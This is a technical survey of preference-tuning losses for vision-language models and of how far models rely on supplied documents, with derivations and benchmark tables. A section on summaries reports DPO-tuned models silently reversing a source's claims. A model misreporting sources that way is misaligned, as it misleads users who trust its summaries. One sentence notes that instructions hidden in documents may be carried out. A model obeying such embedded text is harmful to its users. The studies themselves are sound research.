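The questions in ViLP are deliberately worded to mislead. For this benchmark, introduced in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 questions and generated three images for each. One question states that a soccer ball is typically a sphere, then asks for the shape of the large soccer ball in the image. The images show a sphere, a cube and a ring-shaped torus. The sphere is the prior answer, which the text alone suggests, and the other two are test answers.

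If $q$ is the question and $v$ an image that contradicts expectations, the design asks for

$$P(\text{prior answer} \mid q) \text{ high}, \quad P(\text{test answer} \mid q) \text{ low}, \quad P(\text{test answer} \mid q,v) \text{ high}$$

Luo and colleagues based their test design on human expectations, then checked it with GPT-4o. Without images, the model gave the prior answer 92.3% of the time and never gave a correct test answer. With images, it scored 91.0% on the prior answers and 66.2% on the test answers, compared with 98.3% for people on the test answers. Nearly all of GPT-4o's 66.2% must therefore have come from the images, a conclusion that an ordinary benchmark score cannot support.

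A wrong answer is harder to interpret because the model may have ignored the image, failed to recognize an unusual shape, or broken the rule that answers must be one word. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored only 1.7%, but 97% of its responses broke that rule, and another 43% would have been scored correct without it.

Luo and colleagues also tested versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B after different kinds of preference tuning. The original scored 29.7% on the test answers, and versions tuned with five existing methods scored between 27.8% and 33.0%. With 600 test answers, each score has a sampling error of nearly 2 points, so most of these changes are too small to interpret. On this measure, ordinary preference tuning did not destroy the model's use of images or improve it much. The paper's own method, Image-DPO, which uses an input-contrast loss, reached 34.2%. It also raised accuracy on the prior answers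 from 71.3% to 75.0%, so the tuned model was not simply contradicting the text more often.

### Attributing an answer to parts of the input

Attribution asks which part of the input mattered. The simplest version removes one part at a time. If $x_{-j}$ is the input without part $j$, and $s$ is the answer's score or log probability, the effect of that part is

$$\phi_j = s(x,y) - s(x_{-j},y)$$

Lan and colleagues did this with questions about objects present in the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly said "yes" to 96% of them. It still said "yes" to 90% when the researchers blacked out only the object's pixels, and to 74% when they covered the whole rectangle around the object. The first method left the object's outline visible, which explains part of the difference between 90% and 74%, and the surroundings may have supplied more clues.

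Hiding the object reduced the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", even when the answer stayed the same. Counting changed answers misses such partial effects, but attribution can detect them.

The main weakness of testing a model by deleting parts of its input is redundancy. If a document gives a date twice, deleting either mention may have no effect, although the model needs one of them. Lan and colleagues removed 75% of the image tokens at random, and accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% in two models and did not fall steadily in two others. A small effect from deleting each part therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the whole input.

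Xu and colleagues also tested their reward models by removing parts of the solutions. For the Llama model that scores whole solutions, removing the first half of the steps lowered best-of-eight accuracy from 35.2% to 32.2%, the same drop that deleting the question had caused. Removing the last half lowered it to 32.6%. The question therefore mattered about as much to this model as half of the solution, which fits poorly with the general claim that questions matter little.

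Other studies alter the model's internal processing instead of the input. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) changes the codes that mark each image patch's position and counts how many answers about left and right flip. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes interventions with mirrored pictures, which reverse left and right. Both studies concentrate on questions that the model answers correctly for both the original and the mirrored image. This gives clean evidence about how a model uses a picture, but leaves out the cases where it doesn't use it.

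### Tests that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would start with one model and train several copies of it. One copy would receive ordinary DPO, another DPO with the inputs removed, and a third DPO with an added input-contrast loss. Repeating all three with hard negatives in place of ordinary pairs would separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. Each copy, along with the untuned model, would then take the same tests:

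- questions with the input present and withheld, with scores corrected for chance and empty answers reported separately
- small edits that change the correct answer, checked by people, to measure pair accuracy and the collapse rate
- edits of the same size that leave the correct answer unchanged
- the margin between the two candidate answers before and after each edit

If the loss causes the collapse, ordinary DPO should leave the collapse rate high even with hard negatives, and the input-contrast loss should lower it with or without them. If the data cause it, hard negatives should lower the rate without any change to the loss, and training on them with the inputs removed should achieve little. If an untuned model has an equally high collapse rate, the weakness existed before tuning, and tuning failed to correct it.

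The same edited pairs can test a reward model. Its margin should change sign when an edit reverses which answer is right. If it doesn't, and a language model collapses more often after training on that reward, the reward model is a likely source of the problem. Contrastive decoding could correct cases where the language model's margin moves towards the right answer but not far enough to change what it writes, so these cases are the important ones for people who favour correction during generation.

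## Do input-contrast losses work for the reason given?

Supporters of input-contrast losses present them as DPO, except that the picture changes instead of the answer. But DPO's derivation assumes that both answers share one input, and one step fails when the inputs differ. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* raised this objection in 2025. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* repeated it in 2026 and tried to measure how much harm the failed step does.

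### The term that does not cancel

In the derivation, an answer's reward is its implicit reward plus the partition-function term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels when two answers share an input. If the answer $y_w$ stays fixed and the picture changes from $v$ to $v'$, the term remains:

$$r(v,q,y_w) - r(v',q,y_w) = \hat r_\theta(v,q,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(v',q,y_w) + \beta \log \frac{Z(v,q)}{Z(v',q)}$$

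mDPO's input-contrast loss leaves out the last term, an offset that varies from one pair of pictures to the next. For open-ended answers, nobody can compute it directly.

The omission can even reverse the sign of the comparison. Suppose "brown" and "white" are the only possible answers, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the altered picture is a blurred copy that makes "brown" less certain.

| | True picture | Blurred picture |
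|---|---|---|
| Reward of "brown" | 2 | 1 |
| Reward of "white" | 0 | 0 |
| Reference model's probability of "brown" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| $\beta \log Z$ | 1.99 | 0.88 |
| Probability of "brown" in the exact solution | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| Implicit reward of "brown" in the exact solution | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The reward of "brown" is 1 higher under the true picture, but its implicit reward is 0.11 lower, because its probability had more room to rise under the blurred picture. A model that has reached the exact solution therefore has an input-contrast loss of 0.75, higher than the 0.69 it had before tuning. Further training on this loss would move the model away from the solution.

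When $\beta$ is small, $\beta \log Z$ is close to the highest reward any answer can get for that input, as long as the reference model gives the best answer a reasonable probability. The offset is then roughly the best reward under the true picture minus the best reward under the altered one. It is large when the altered picture is black or badly cropped and has no good answer, and small when the picture has been edited so that it has a correct answer of its own.

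*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* calls the offset uncontrollable and argues that it shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily for each example. But if the offset is treated as a fixed number $c$, it does not change the direction in which a pair pushes the implicit rewards. It changes the pair's gradient weight from $\sigma(-d)$ to $\sigma(-d-c)$, where $d$ is the difference in implicit rewards. In the example, leaving out the offset raises the weight from 0.27 to 0.53, so the loss pushes too hard on that pair and continues to push after it should have stopped.

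An offset that varies between pairs isn't necessarily harmful. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds one deliberately, giving each pair of answers a target margin that depends on the difference in their PMI with the prompt. The offset missing from mDPO was not designed for such a purpose. A developer could also try to learn the missing offset. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that the partition function does not cancel when training uses single answers instead of pairs, so it has to be learned explicitly.

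mDPO's loss has no missing term if the reward is the implicit reward itself. Multiplying the reference model's probabilities by $e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}$ gives the tuned model's probabilities, which add up to one, so $Z$ is 1 for every input. But the loss then compares the factors by which tuning raised the answer's probability under each picture, whereas a person would compare how well the answer fits each picture.

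### Why the difference between two margins avoids the problem

C²-DPO compares margins, and each partition function cancels within its own margin. For a full input $x$ and a degraded input $x'$,

$$\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - \big(r(x',y_w) - r(x',y_l)\big) = \mathrm{CPG}(x,x')$$

because $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs in the first bracket, and $\beta \log Z(x')$ does the same in the second. In the example, the margin of "brown" over "white" is 2 for the true picture and 1 for the blurred one, whether one uses the reward or the implicit reward. The gain is 1 either way.

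This does not fully derive C²-DPO's loss. The Bradley-Terry model describes a labeller choosing between two answers, but no labeller chose between two margins. Ko and colleagues instead start with the constrained problem of minimizing the ordinary DPO loss while keeping both the gain and the degraded margin at or above zero. They then replace each constraint with a smooth loss, which is looser than the original because it keeps rewarding a larger gain after the constraint has been met.

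SymMPO, the method in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, avoids the offset by finding a similar picture and writing a correct answer for it. It applies DPO under each picture, with the other picture's answer as the rejected one. If $y$ is right for $v$ and $y'$ for $v'$, the two margins add up to

$$\big(r(v,y) - r(v,y')\big) + \big(r(v',y') - r(v',y)\big)$$

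which is the same difference between margins as in C²-DPO. A symmetrical input-contrast loss, which compares each answer under both pictures, rearranges the same four rewards. Its two offsets are equal and opposite, but each sits inside its own logarithm, so they only partly compensate for each other.

The SymMPO researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with three methods on the same 21,400 examples. The AMBER column here gives accuracy on questions about the picture.

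| Training | Object HalBench, descriptions with invented objects | MMHalBench score | AMBER accuracy | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9% | 2.44 | 71.3% | 40.2% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 2.71 | 80.6% | 42.8% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 2.89 | 82.6% | 44.3% |

On AMBER, mDPO scored 9.3 points higher than DPO despite the missing term, and SymMPO gained another 2.0. Those 2.0 points may not come from the corrected formula, because SymMPO also had a second correct answer for each example. Without its anchor, SymMPO scored 2.39 on MMHalBench, below mDPO. Both methods did worse than DPO on Object HalBench, which the researchers attribute to noise in the captions they used to build the answers.

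### Putting both pictures into one input

IC-VCO, the method in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, gives the model both pictures at once. The shared input $M$ contains $v$ and $v'$ in random order, and the prompt ends with an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". If $\hat q$ is the question with the instruction that points to $v$, the main loss is

$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(M,\hat q,y) - \hat r_\theta(M,\hat q,y')\big)$$

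Both answers now have the same input, so the partition function cancels. The model still has to compare the pictures to choose correctly, because changing "first" to "second" reverses which answer is right.

Users normally supply one picture, so the method also applies ordinary DPO to each picture on its own. The full loss for $v$ is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(0.75\,(L_{\text{multi}} + L_{\text{anchor,multi}}) + 1.75\,(L_{\text{single}} + L_{\text{anchor,single}}) + 0.3\,L_{\text{distil}}\Big)$$

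and training adds the mirrored loss for $v'$. The last term, a form of distillation, pulls the one-picture preference towards the two-picture preference. It applies only when the two-picture comparison favours the right answer and does so more confidently.

IC-VCO averaged 62.83 over five benchmarks when LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave was trained on synthetic pictures, compared with 61.64 for mDPO. With edited pictures, the averages were 63.35 and 62.02. On LLaVA-OneVision, IC-VCO beat the best competing method by smaller margins of 0.26 and 0.48 points.

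The corrected formula may not be the cause of the 1.19-point lead over mDPO. About two thirds of that lead came from BLINK, a test of visual perception that includes questions about several pictures at once. Training on two-picture inputs could help there even if the partition function made no difference.

The shared input also introduced a bias towards one position. Near the end of training, the two-picture comparison was correct 8.4 points more often when the target picture came second. For the one-picture comparison, the difference was only 0.6 points.

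### The mismatch test

IC-VCO could not calculate the offset, so it looked for the offset's practical effect. It trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with a loss that compares one answer under two pictures. The second model scored 1.97 points lower with synthetic pictures and 0.56 points lower with edited ones.

They also reintroduced a mismatch into the two-picture version by comparing the same answer under two instructions, one pointing to the first picture and one to the second. This also hurt performance, but less. They suggest that changing the instruction disturbs the input less than changing the picture does.

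These results fit the objection, but the test changed more than the partition functions. DPO trains the model to prefer the right answer to a wrong one for a given picture. The alternative loss never makes that comparison, so it could do worse even if the offset were zero. And the offset may well have been small, because every altered picture in both datasets has its own correct answer.

The smaller loss with edited pictures could also have two explanations. Edited pictures resemble their originals more closely, so their partition functions are probably closer too. But the model also has less chance to lower an input-contrast loss by recognizing them as artificial, and this would produce the same pattern.

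The full mDPO method, which keeps the DPO loss and adds the picture comparison to it, beat DPO in all four of the study's comparisons, by 0.16 to 1.62 points. An input-contrast loss can therefore still be useful when added to DPO, despite the missing term.

mDPO also has an anchor, however, and the DPO baseline does not. Removing the anchor from IC-VCO lowered its score with edited pictures from 63.35 to 61.15. That drop of 2.2 points is larger than IC-VCO's 1.33-point lead over mDPO on the same data, and larger than any of mDPO's leads over DPO. Removing the one-picture losses cost 0.66 points and removing the distillation term 0.31. Without a run of DPO plus an anchor, the study cannot show how much of mDPO's advantage came from comparing pictures.

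### The reply from information theory

DPO's derivation may be the wrong justification for input-contrast losses. These losses can also be read as training a classifier to tell matched input-answer pairs from mismatched ones, and such a classifier estimates PMI.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, use this reasoning for models that draw pictures. The input $x$ is a label naming what to draw, and the answer $y$ is the picture. They give each combination a score $s(x,y)$ and minimize

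$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}} \log \sigma\big(s(x,y)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}} \log \sigma\big(-s(x,y)\big)$$

where the mismatched examples come from shuffling the labels. The value $\sigma(s)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a combination is matched. With equal numbers of both kinds, the correct probability is $p(x,y)/\big(p(x,y)+p(x)p(y)\big)$, so the best possible score is

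$$s^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} = \mathrm{PMI}(x;y)$$

The proof does not use a reward, a Bradley-Terry model or a partition function. Chen and colleagues then set $s$ equal to DPO's implicit reward. This trains the model towards the distribution that context-aware decoding produces by running the model twice.

A normalizing term returns at this step because a model's probabilities must add up to one for each label, so its implicit reward cannot equal the PMI everywhere. The exact correction depends on the label. Chen and colleagues prove that the right weight on the mismatched examples, chosen separately for each label, would supply it. Since those weights are hard to calculate, they use a single weight for all labels and tune it by experiment. Their chosen values ranged from 50 to 1,000 across models.

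mDPO's loss is slightly different, because it uses only the difference between two scores. If the altered input is a random input from the same data, the best scores satisfy

$$s(x,y) - s(x',y) = \mathrm{PMI}(x;y) - \mathrm{PMI}(x';y)$$

An input-contrast loss determines the PMI between input and answer only up to a function of the answer. This matters in practice because a model can lower an answer's probability under both inputs without increasing the loss. DPO instead leaves a function of the input undetermined.

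Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they applied the DPO loss to the same picture with a right and a wrong label. They measured quality with FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better).

| Training | LlamaGen-L, FID | VAR-d24, FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.00 | 6.20 |
| DPO loss on right and wrong labels | 61.69 | 7.53 |
| Raising matched probabilities and lowering mismatched ones, without a reference model | 12.22 | 5.55 |
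| Condition contrastive alignment | 3.43 | 2.63 |

During the DPO run, the probability of the correctly labelled pictures kept falling, which may explain why LlamaGen-L collapsed. Scoring the matched and mismatched cases separately gave much better results. This supports the PMI reading, but it also shows that an input-contrast loss based only on differences can fail badly.

The PMI interpretation fits mDPO less well because mDPO's altered pictures are usually crops. A classifier that compares whole photographs with crops partly learns to recognize crops, so its score no longer estimates PMI. Random pictures would fit the theory, but they worked less well than crops in Wang and colleagues' tests.

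### Comparing written principles

SAMI (self-supervised alignment with mutual information) applies a related idea to text. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, wanted a model to follow written principles, such as being helpful and harmless, without any preference labels. For each question $q$, they give the model $n$ different sets of principles $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and have it write a response $y_j$ under each. They then calculate the probability of every response under every set and maximize

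$$\frac{1}{2n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid q,c_j)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \pi(y_k \mid q,c_j)} + \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid q,c_j)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \pi(y_j \mid q,c_k)} \right)$$

The first fraction compares different responses under the same principles, as DPO does, while the second compares one response under different principles, as an input-contrast loss does. If a response has a probability of 0.02 under its own principles and 0.005 under the only alternative, the mean is 0.0125 and the second logarithm is log(0.02/0.0125), or 0.47. This logarithm would be zero if the principles made no difference, and it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69. The average of each logarithm is a lower bound on the mutual information between principles and responses.

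After three rounds of training, Mistral-7B followed the principles better than the original model in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness and 77% on harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length. With Llama-3-70B, the win rate on summaries was up to 68% for principles used in training and 67% for new ones. The result for new principles suggests that the model had learned to use the principles in its prompt rather than memorizing a few styles.

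*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), a follow-up with Llama-3.1-8B, reports that SAMI's responses beat DPO's at following principles 57.5% of the time. The team first tried training on responses written by the base model itself, as in the original method, but ended up using responses from a stronger model.

SAMI shows that comparing inputs can work without DPO's derivation, although it always compares responses too. Fränken and colleagues warn that too much training on SAMI's objective can produce gibberish, as PAPO's bonus did with pictures. They limited the number of updates in the early rounds to keep the model close to its starting point.

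A connection with mutual information does not by itself favour input-contrast losses, because *InfoPO* (2025) derives ordinary DPO as an estimate of conditional mutual information too. That derivation holds the prompt fixed, so the quantity DPO estimates does not measure how much the answer depends on the prompt.

### What each part of the loss contributes

Wang and colleagues removed mDPO's two added terms separately, using Bunny-3B.

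| Training | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, descriptions with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO with anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO with input contrast | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| DPO with both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0% |

The input contrast helped more than the anchor on both tests, so the anchor alone cannot explain mDPO's success here. But the two together raised the MMHalBench score by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. Plausibly, the model can satisfy the contrast by making good answers less likely, and the anchor prevents this. MMHalBench has only 96 questions, so the size of this interaction is uncertain.

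C²-DPO's parts depend on each other even more. The table gives the percentage of responses with hallucinations in Ko and colleagues' experiments. Calibration is the term that raises the contextual preference gain.

| Training | LLaVA-7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-7B, AMBER | Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with captions | 5.9 | 14.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| With calibration | 5.9 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
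| With DPO on the input without captions | 7.1 | 15.9 | 3.3 | 22.5 |
| With both (C²-DPO) | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1.6 | 16.1 |

Neither addition helped on its own, and each made at least one model worse. So removing the offset from the comparison was not enough to help. mDPO's input contrast has the offset and still helped without an anchor, though the studies used different models and data.

The differences on Object HalBench are small. With 300 descriptions, a rate of 5.9% has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. Ko and colleagues also used results on this test to choose the weights of the two terms. For LLaVA, lowering the calibration weight from 0.3 to 0.1 gave a rate of 7.4%, worse than using neither term. Both models improved on both tests when the terms were combined, which is better evidence than any single figure.

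### How the loss can fall without better use of the picture

Suppose that three models are tuned with an input-contrast loss at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and that the log probability of a correct caption changes as follows:

| | Change under the true picture | Change under the altered picture | Input-contrast loss | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +10 | −20 | 0.049 | 0.313 |
| Model B | 0 | −30 | 0.049 | 0.693 |
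| Model C | −20 | −50 | 0.049 | 2.127 |

All three models have an implicit reward 3 higher under the true picture, so their input-contrast loss is the same. But Model C has become much less likely to write the correct caption for the true picture. The anchor penalizes this strongly, which may be why removing the anchor hurt IC-VCO so much.

The anchor does not rule out Model B, which has learned nothing new about the true picture and only made the caption less likely under the altered one. This can be the right response if the altered picture hides the evidence. But a model could get the same result by detecting a crop or mask and lowering the probability of any detailed caption. Users mostly supply ordinary pictures, so the training helps them only if what the model learns from altered pictures also applies to ordinary ones.

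In one experiment, Wang and colleagues added two anchors to mDPO. One pushes down the reward of the rejected answer, and the other pushes down the reward of the chosen answer when the picture is cropped. With standard mDPO, 27.0% of descriptions on Object HalBench had invented objects. This rose to 29.3% with the rejected-answer anchor and to 34.7% with both. Directly making the chosen answer unlikely under a crop did not help, perhaps because many of the answers were still correct for the crop.

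C²-DPO's extra DPO term on the degraded input is meant to block the equivalent shortcut. Calibration alone gave poor results, which is consistent with the model taking that shortcut. The two margins, reported separately, would show whether it did, but Ko and colleagues do not report them that way for that run.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could calculate the missing term exactly by using questions with a short list of possible answers, such as ten colours. If the reward were 1 for the correct colour and 0 for the others, the partition function would be a sum of ten terms, which they could compute from the reference model.

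The altered pictures should include edited ones, which change the object's colour, and masked ones, which hide the object. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the offset would be near 0 for most edited pictures, because they also have a correct answer, and close to 1 for masked pictures, because no answer earns a reward.

The researchers would train copies of one model with DPO plus each of these additions, with and without an anchor:

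- no further term
- the usual input-contrast loss
- the input-contrast loss with the exact offset restored
- the difference between two margins

Researchers would choose the weights on separate questions and repeat each run several times. The final test would use new pictures with small edits that change the correct colour, along with kinds of damage absent from training. For every picture, they would record the probability the model assigns to each colour before and after tuning.

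If the missing partition functions cause the problem, restoring the offset should improve accuracy after training on masked pictures but make little difference after training on edited ones. If the anchor accounts for most of the improvement, DPO with an anchor should perform as well as the more elaborate losses. If the PMI explanation is right, the usual input-contrast loss should increase the PMI between new pictures and their correct answers, even without the offset. If the model has only learned to recognize damaged pictures, its probabilities should change when pictures are masked as they were in training, but its accuracy on newly edited pictures should stay the same.

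## How much should a model rely on its input?

Context-DPO and context-aware decoding make a model more likely to repeat a document's claims. Some researchers think a system given a document should answer from it even when the document is wrong. Others think a model should weigh the document against what it already knows and ignore some details of the input.

### The case for answering from the document

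When a model answers from a known document, users can check the answer there, and developers can update the system by replacing the document. Neither is possible when the model answers from memory. Memory is also of little use for events after a model's training data ended. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, asked six models about such events. Without a passage, the models answered 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions correctly. With a passage containing the right answer, they answered 72% to 87% correctly.

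For some tasks, a model's output should be judged only against the input document. A summary should report an article's claims, including false ones, and a system that extracts information from a doctor's notes should keep the symptoms a patient described, however unlikely they are. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested summaries of 940 pairs of documents written from shared templates. Each document presents a claim as the finding of a large study. In one version, the claim agrees with what models believe, and in the other it contradicts what they believe. The researchers counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The gap in the table is the percentage of summaries that were faithful when the claim agreed with what models believe, minus the percentage when it contradicted what they believe.

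| Model | Gap after supervised tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

DPO also made the failures harder to notice. On health, science and social topics, the larger Tulu model reversed the source's claim without warning in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a larger overall gap, 32.3 points, but on these topics it usually failed by refusing, which a user can see.

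Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO still added 11.5 points to an 8.7-point gap in a controlled run without the safety data.

### The case for weighing the document

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions, using documents in which the answer had been altered by different amounts. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both followed it in about 90% of cases.

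Models followed a document less often when its answer was far from their own, or when they were more confident in their own answer. They are therefore more likely to accept an error if it is plausible. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of a psychiatric drug as 20 mg, although the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document's altered figure of 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the altered figure was 300 mg.

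Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers with and without the document and chose the one whose probability was higher relative to other answers of its kind. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which it kept a wrong answer despite a correct document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the goal situated faithfulness, meaning that a model answers correctly whether the document is right or wrong. They measure it as the average of two accuracies:

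$$SF = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{true}} + \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{false}}}{2}$$

A model that always repeats the document scores 50%, and one that ignores documents scores $a$, its accuracy without them. The highest possible score is $(1+a)/2$, because a false document can't help a model answer a question it would otherwise get wrong.

One of their tests uses real factual mistakes from Reddit posts. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the questions correctly with no document, 94.9% with a true one and 12.5% with a false one. Its situated faithfulness, the average of the last two scores, was 53.7%, so it would have done much better by ignoring the documents. But that average gives true and false documents equal weight, and few search systems are likely to return false documents half the time.

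Preference tuning can also teach this kind of judgment. Huang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B write one line of reasoning that trusts the right source and another that trusts the wrong one, then applied DPO with the first as the chosen answer. The document is right in some pairs and wrong in others, so the model can't fit the data by always trusting it or always rejecting it. Average situated faithfulness over six datasets was 51.0% when the document was simply placed in the prompt, 53.5% when the model also reasoned about which source to trust, and 62.4% after training.

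The examples need careful matching, or the model can learn to recognize the false documents by their style. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization (2026)* describes four versions of each question, with no added context or with context that is correct, misleading or irrelevant. The added texts have similar framing, and the correct and misleading ones sound about equally confident. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs (2026)* reports that when passages containing the answer came from one dataset and passages lacking it came from another, models tended to answer or abstain according to the dataset. Pairing each question with both kinds of passage gave the best results in most cases.

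### False passages and the wording of the prompt

Lai and Huang wrote a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each of 3,629 questions about news events. In their ordinary prompt, they tell the model to give the answer it believes is correct if the passage contradicts its knowledge. In a second prompt, they tell it to check whether the passage is relevant, consistent and sufficient, but to use the passage as the main basis for its answer. The table covers events the models could have learned about in training.

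| Model | False answer adopted, ordinary prompt | False answer adopted, checking prompt | Correct with true passage, ordinary prompt | Correct with true passage, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |

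Asking models to check the passage made them worse with both false and true passages. A false passage can pass the check because it is relevant and consistent, and the model is then instructed to rely on it. With true passages, the models mostly lost points by declining to answer.

A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. GPT-5.1 then recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost under the checking prompt. With true passages, every model's accuracy stayed within one point of its accuracy under the ordinary prompt.

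The warning helped much less with events after training. With the warning, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers about these events, compared with 82.3% under the ordinary prompt. A model can't check a passage against knowledge it doesn't have. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the answers. No person checked the grades, although a second model agreed with 92% of them in a sample.

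### Documents that used to be right

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, used real reversals in official guidance instead of invented facts. They collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy, then gave models the old guidance on questions the models could answer correctly without it.

On medical questions, an outdated document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. An instruction to follow the document when it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. With up-to-date documents, the six open models tested corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier medical errors.

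The researchers also took 50 reversals and changed only the date of the question, so that the same document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. A perfect model would always give the old answer on the earlier date and never on the later one, a difference of 100 percentage points. With dates alone, the difference was 12 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 14 for Llama-3.1-70B. When the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the differences rose to 100 and 94. The models could use this information when it was given, but they rarely worked out from the dates alone whether the guidance still applied.

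### What stronger reliance does with a false passage

Methods that make a model rely more on a passage also make it rely more on the passage's errors. On 902 of the recent events, telling o4-mini to prefer the passage, without asking it to check anything, raised the rate at which it adopted false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%. The other four models tested with this prompt also adopted more false answers.

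The same is true of context-aware decoding. In the earlier two-word example, it made the word that the document supported more likely than the other. If that word is an error in the document, decoding has turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about the method in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* Context-DPO has the same weakness.

Chen and colleagues propose having the model write out the passage's answer and its own, identify the claim on which they differ, and then decide between them. On deliberately altered passages, this procedure raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%, while a simpler instruction to override the passage when it contradicts established facts raised it to 73.5%. Three Claude models gained 2 to 5 points from the longer procedure. Inserting errors into the written reasoning strongly affected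 Gemini's answers but not Claude's, so similar improvements in accuracy may come from different processes.

Instructions hidden in a document are another reason for selective reliance, since a model that follows everything it reads may carry them out.

### Details that should not affect the answer

Irrelevant details in an input can also influence a model. *Reading Too Much into Context (2026)* tested five models on claims about wind energy after showing them texts on other subjects. The texts contained no evidence about the claims, yet all five models accepted more false claims after seeing them. Acceptance rose 14 points more for false claims than for true ones, but the models already accepted about 89% of the true claims, which left less room for an increase.

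Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, train models to disregard such details. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's stated race or gender, and used a language model to sort them into three groups:

- In 1,737 invariant pairs, both people should get the same advice, as with cooking instructions.
- In 379 dependent pairs, the correct answer differs, as with requests for notable female or male filmmakers.
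- In 466 agnostic pairs, either approach is acceptable, as with advice before a blind date.

Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot enforce invariance. GRPO, like DPO, never compares results across inputs. For each prompt separately, it subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two answers for a woman have rewards of 8 and 10, and two for a man have rewards of 2 and 4, both pairs become −1 and +1, and the gap between the pairs disappears.

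The reward model can also encourage different treatment. When Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under both prompts of a pair, the answers received rewards about 0.24 higher on average under the prompt naming a white or male person. GRPO removes this constant difference. But answers also scored slightly higher under the prompt they were written for, by 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus can favour some answers over others within a group, so GRPO can train the model to tailor its answers.

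Directly comparing average rewards under the two prompts isn't safe either, because rewards for different prompts aren't on a common scale. Demir and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing both sets of answers under one prompt. A simple program $\tau$ swaps the words for race or gender, turning "She can call tomorrow" into "He can call tomorrow". If $y$ and $y'$ are answers to prompts $x$ and $x'$, training adds the penalty

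$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}\,r(x,\tau(y'))\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,r(x',y') - \mathbb{E}\,r(x',\tau(y))\Big)^2$$

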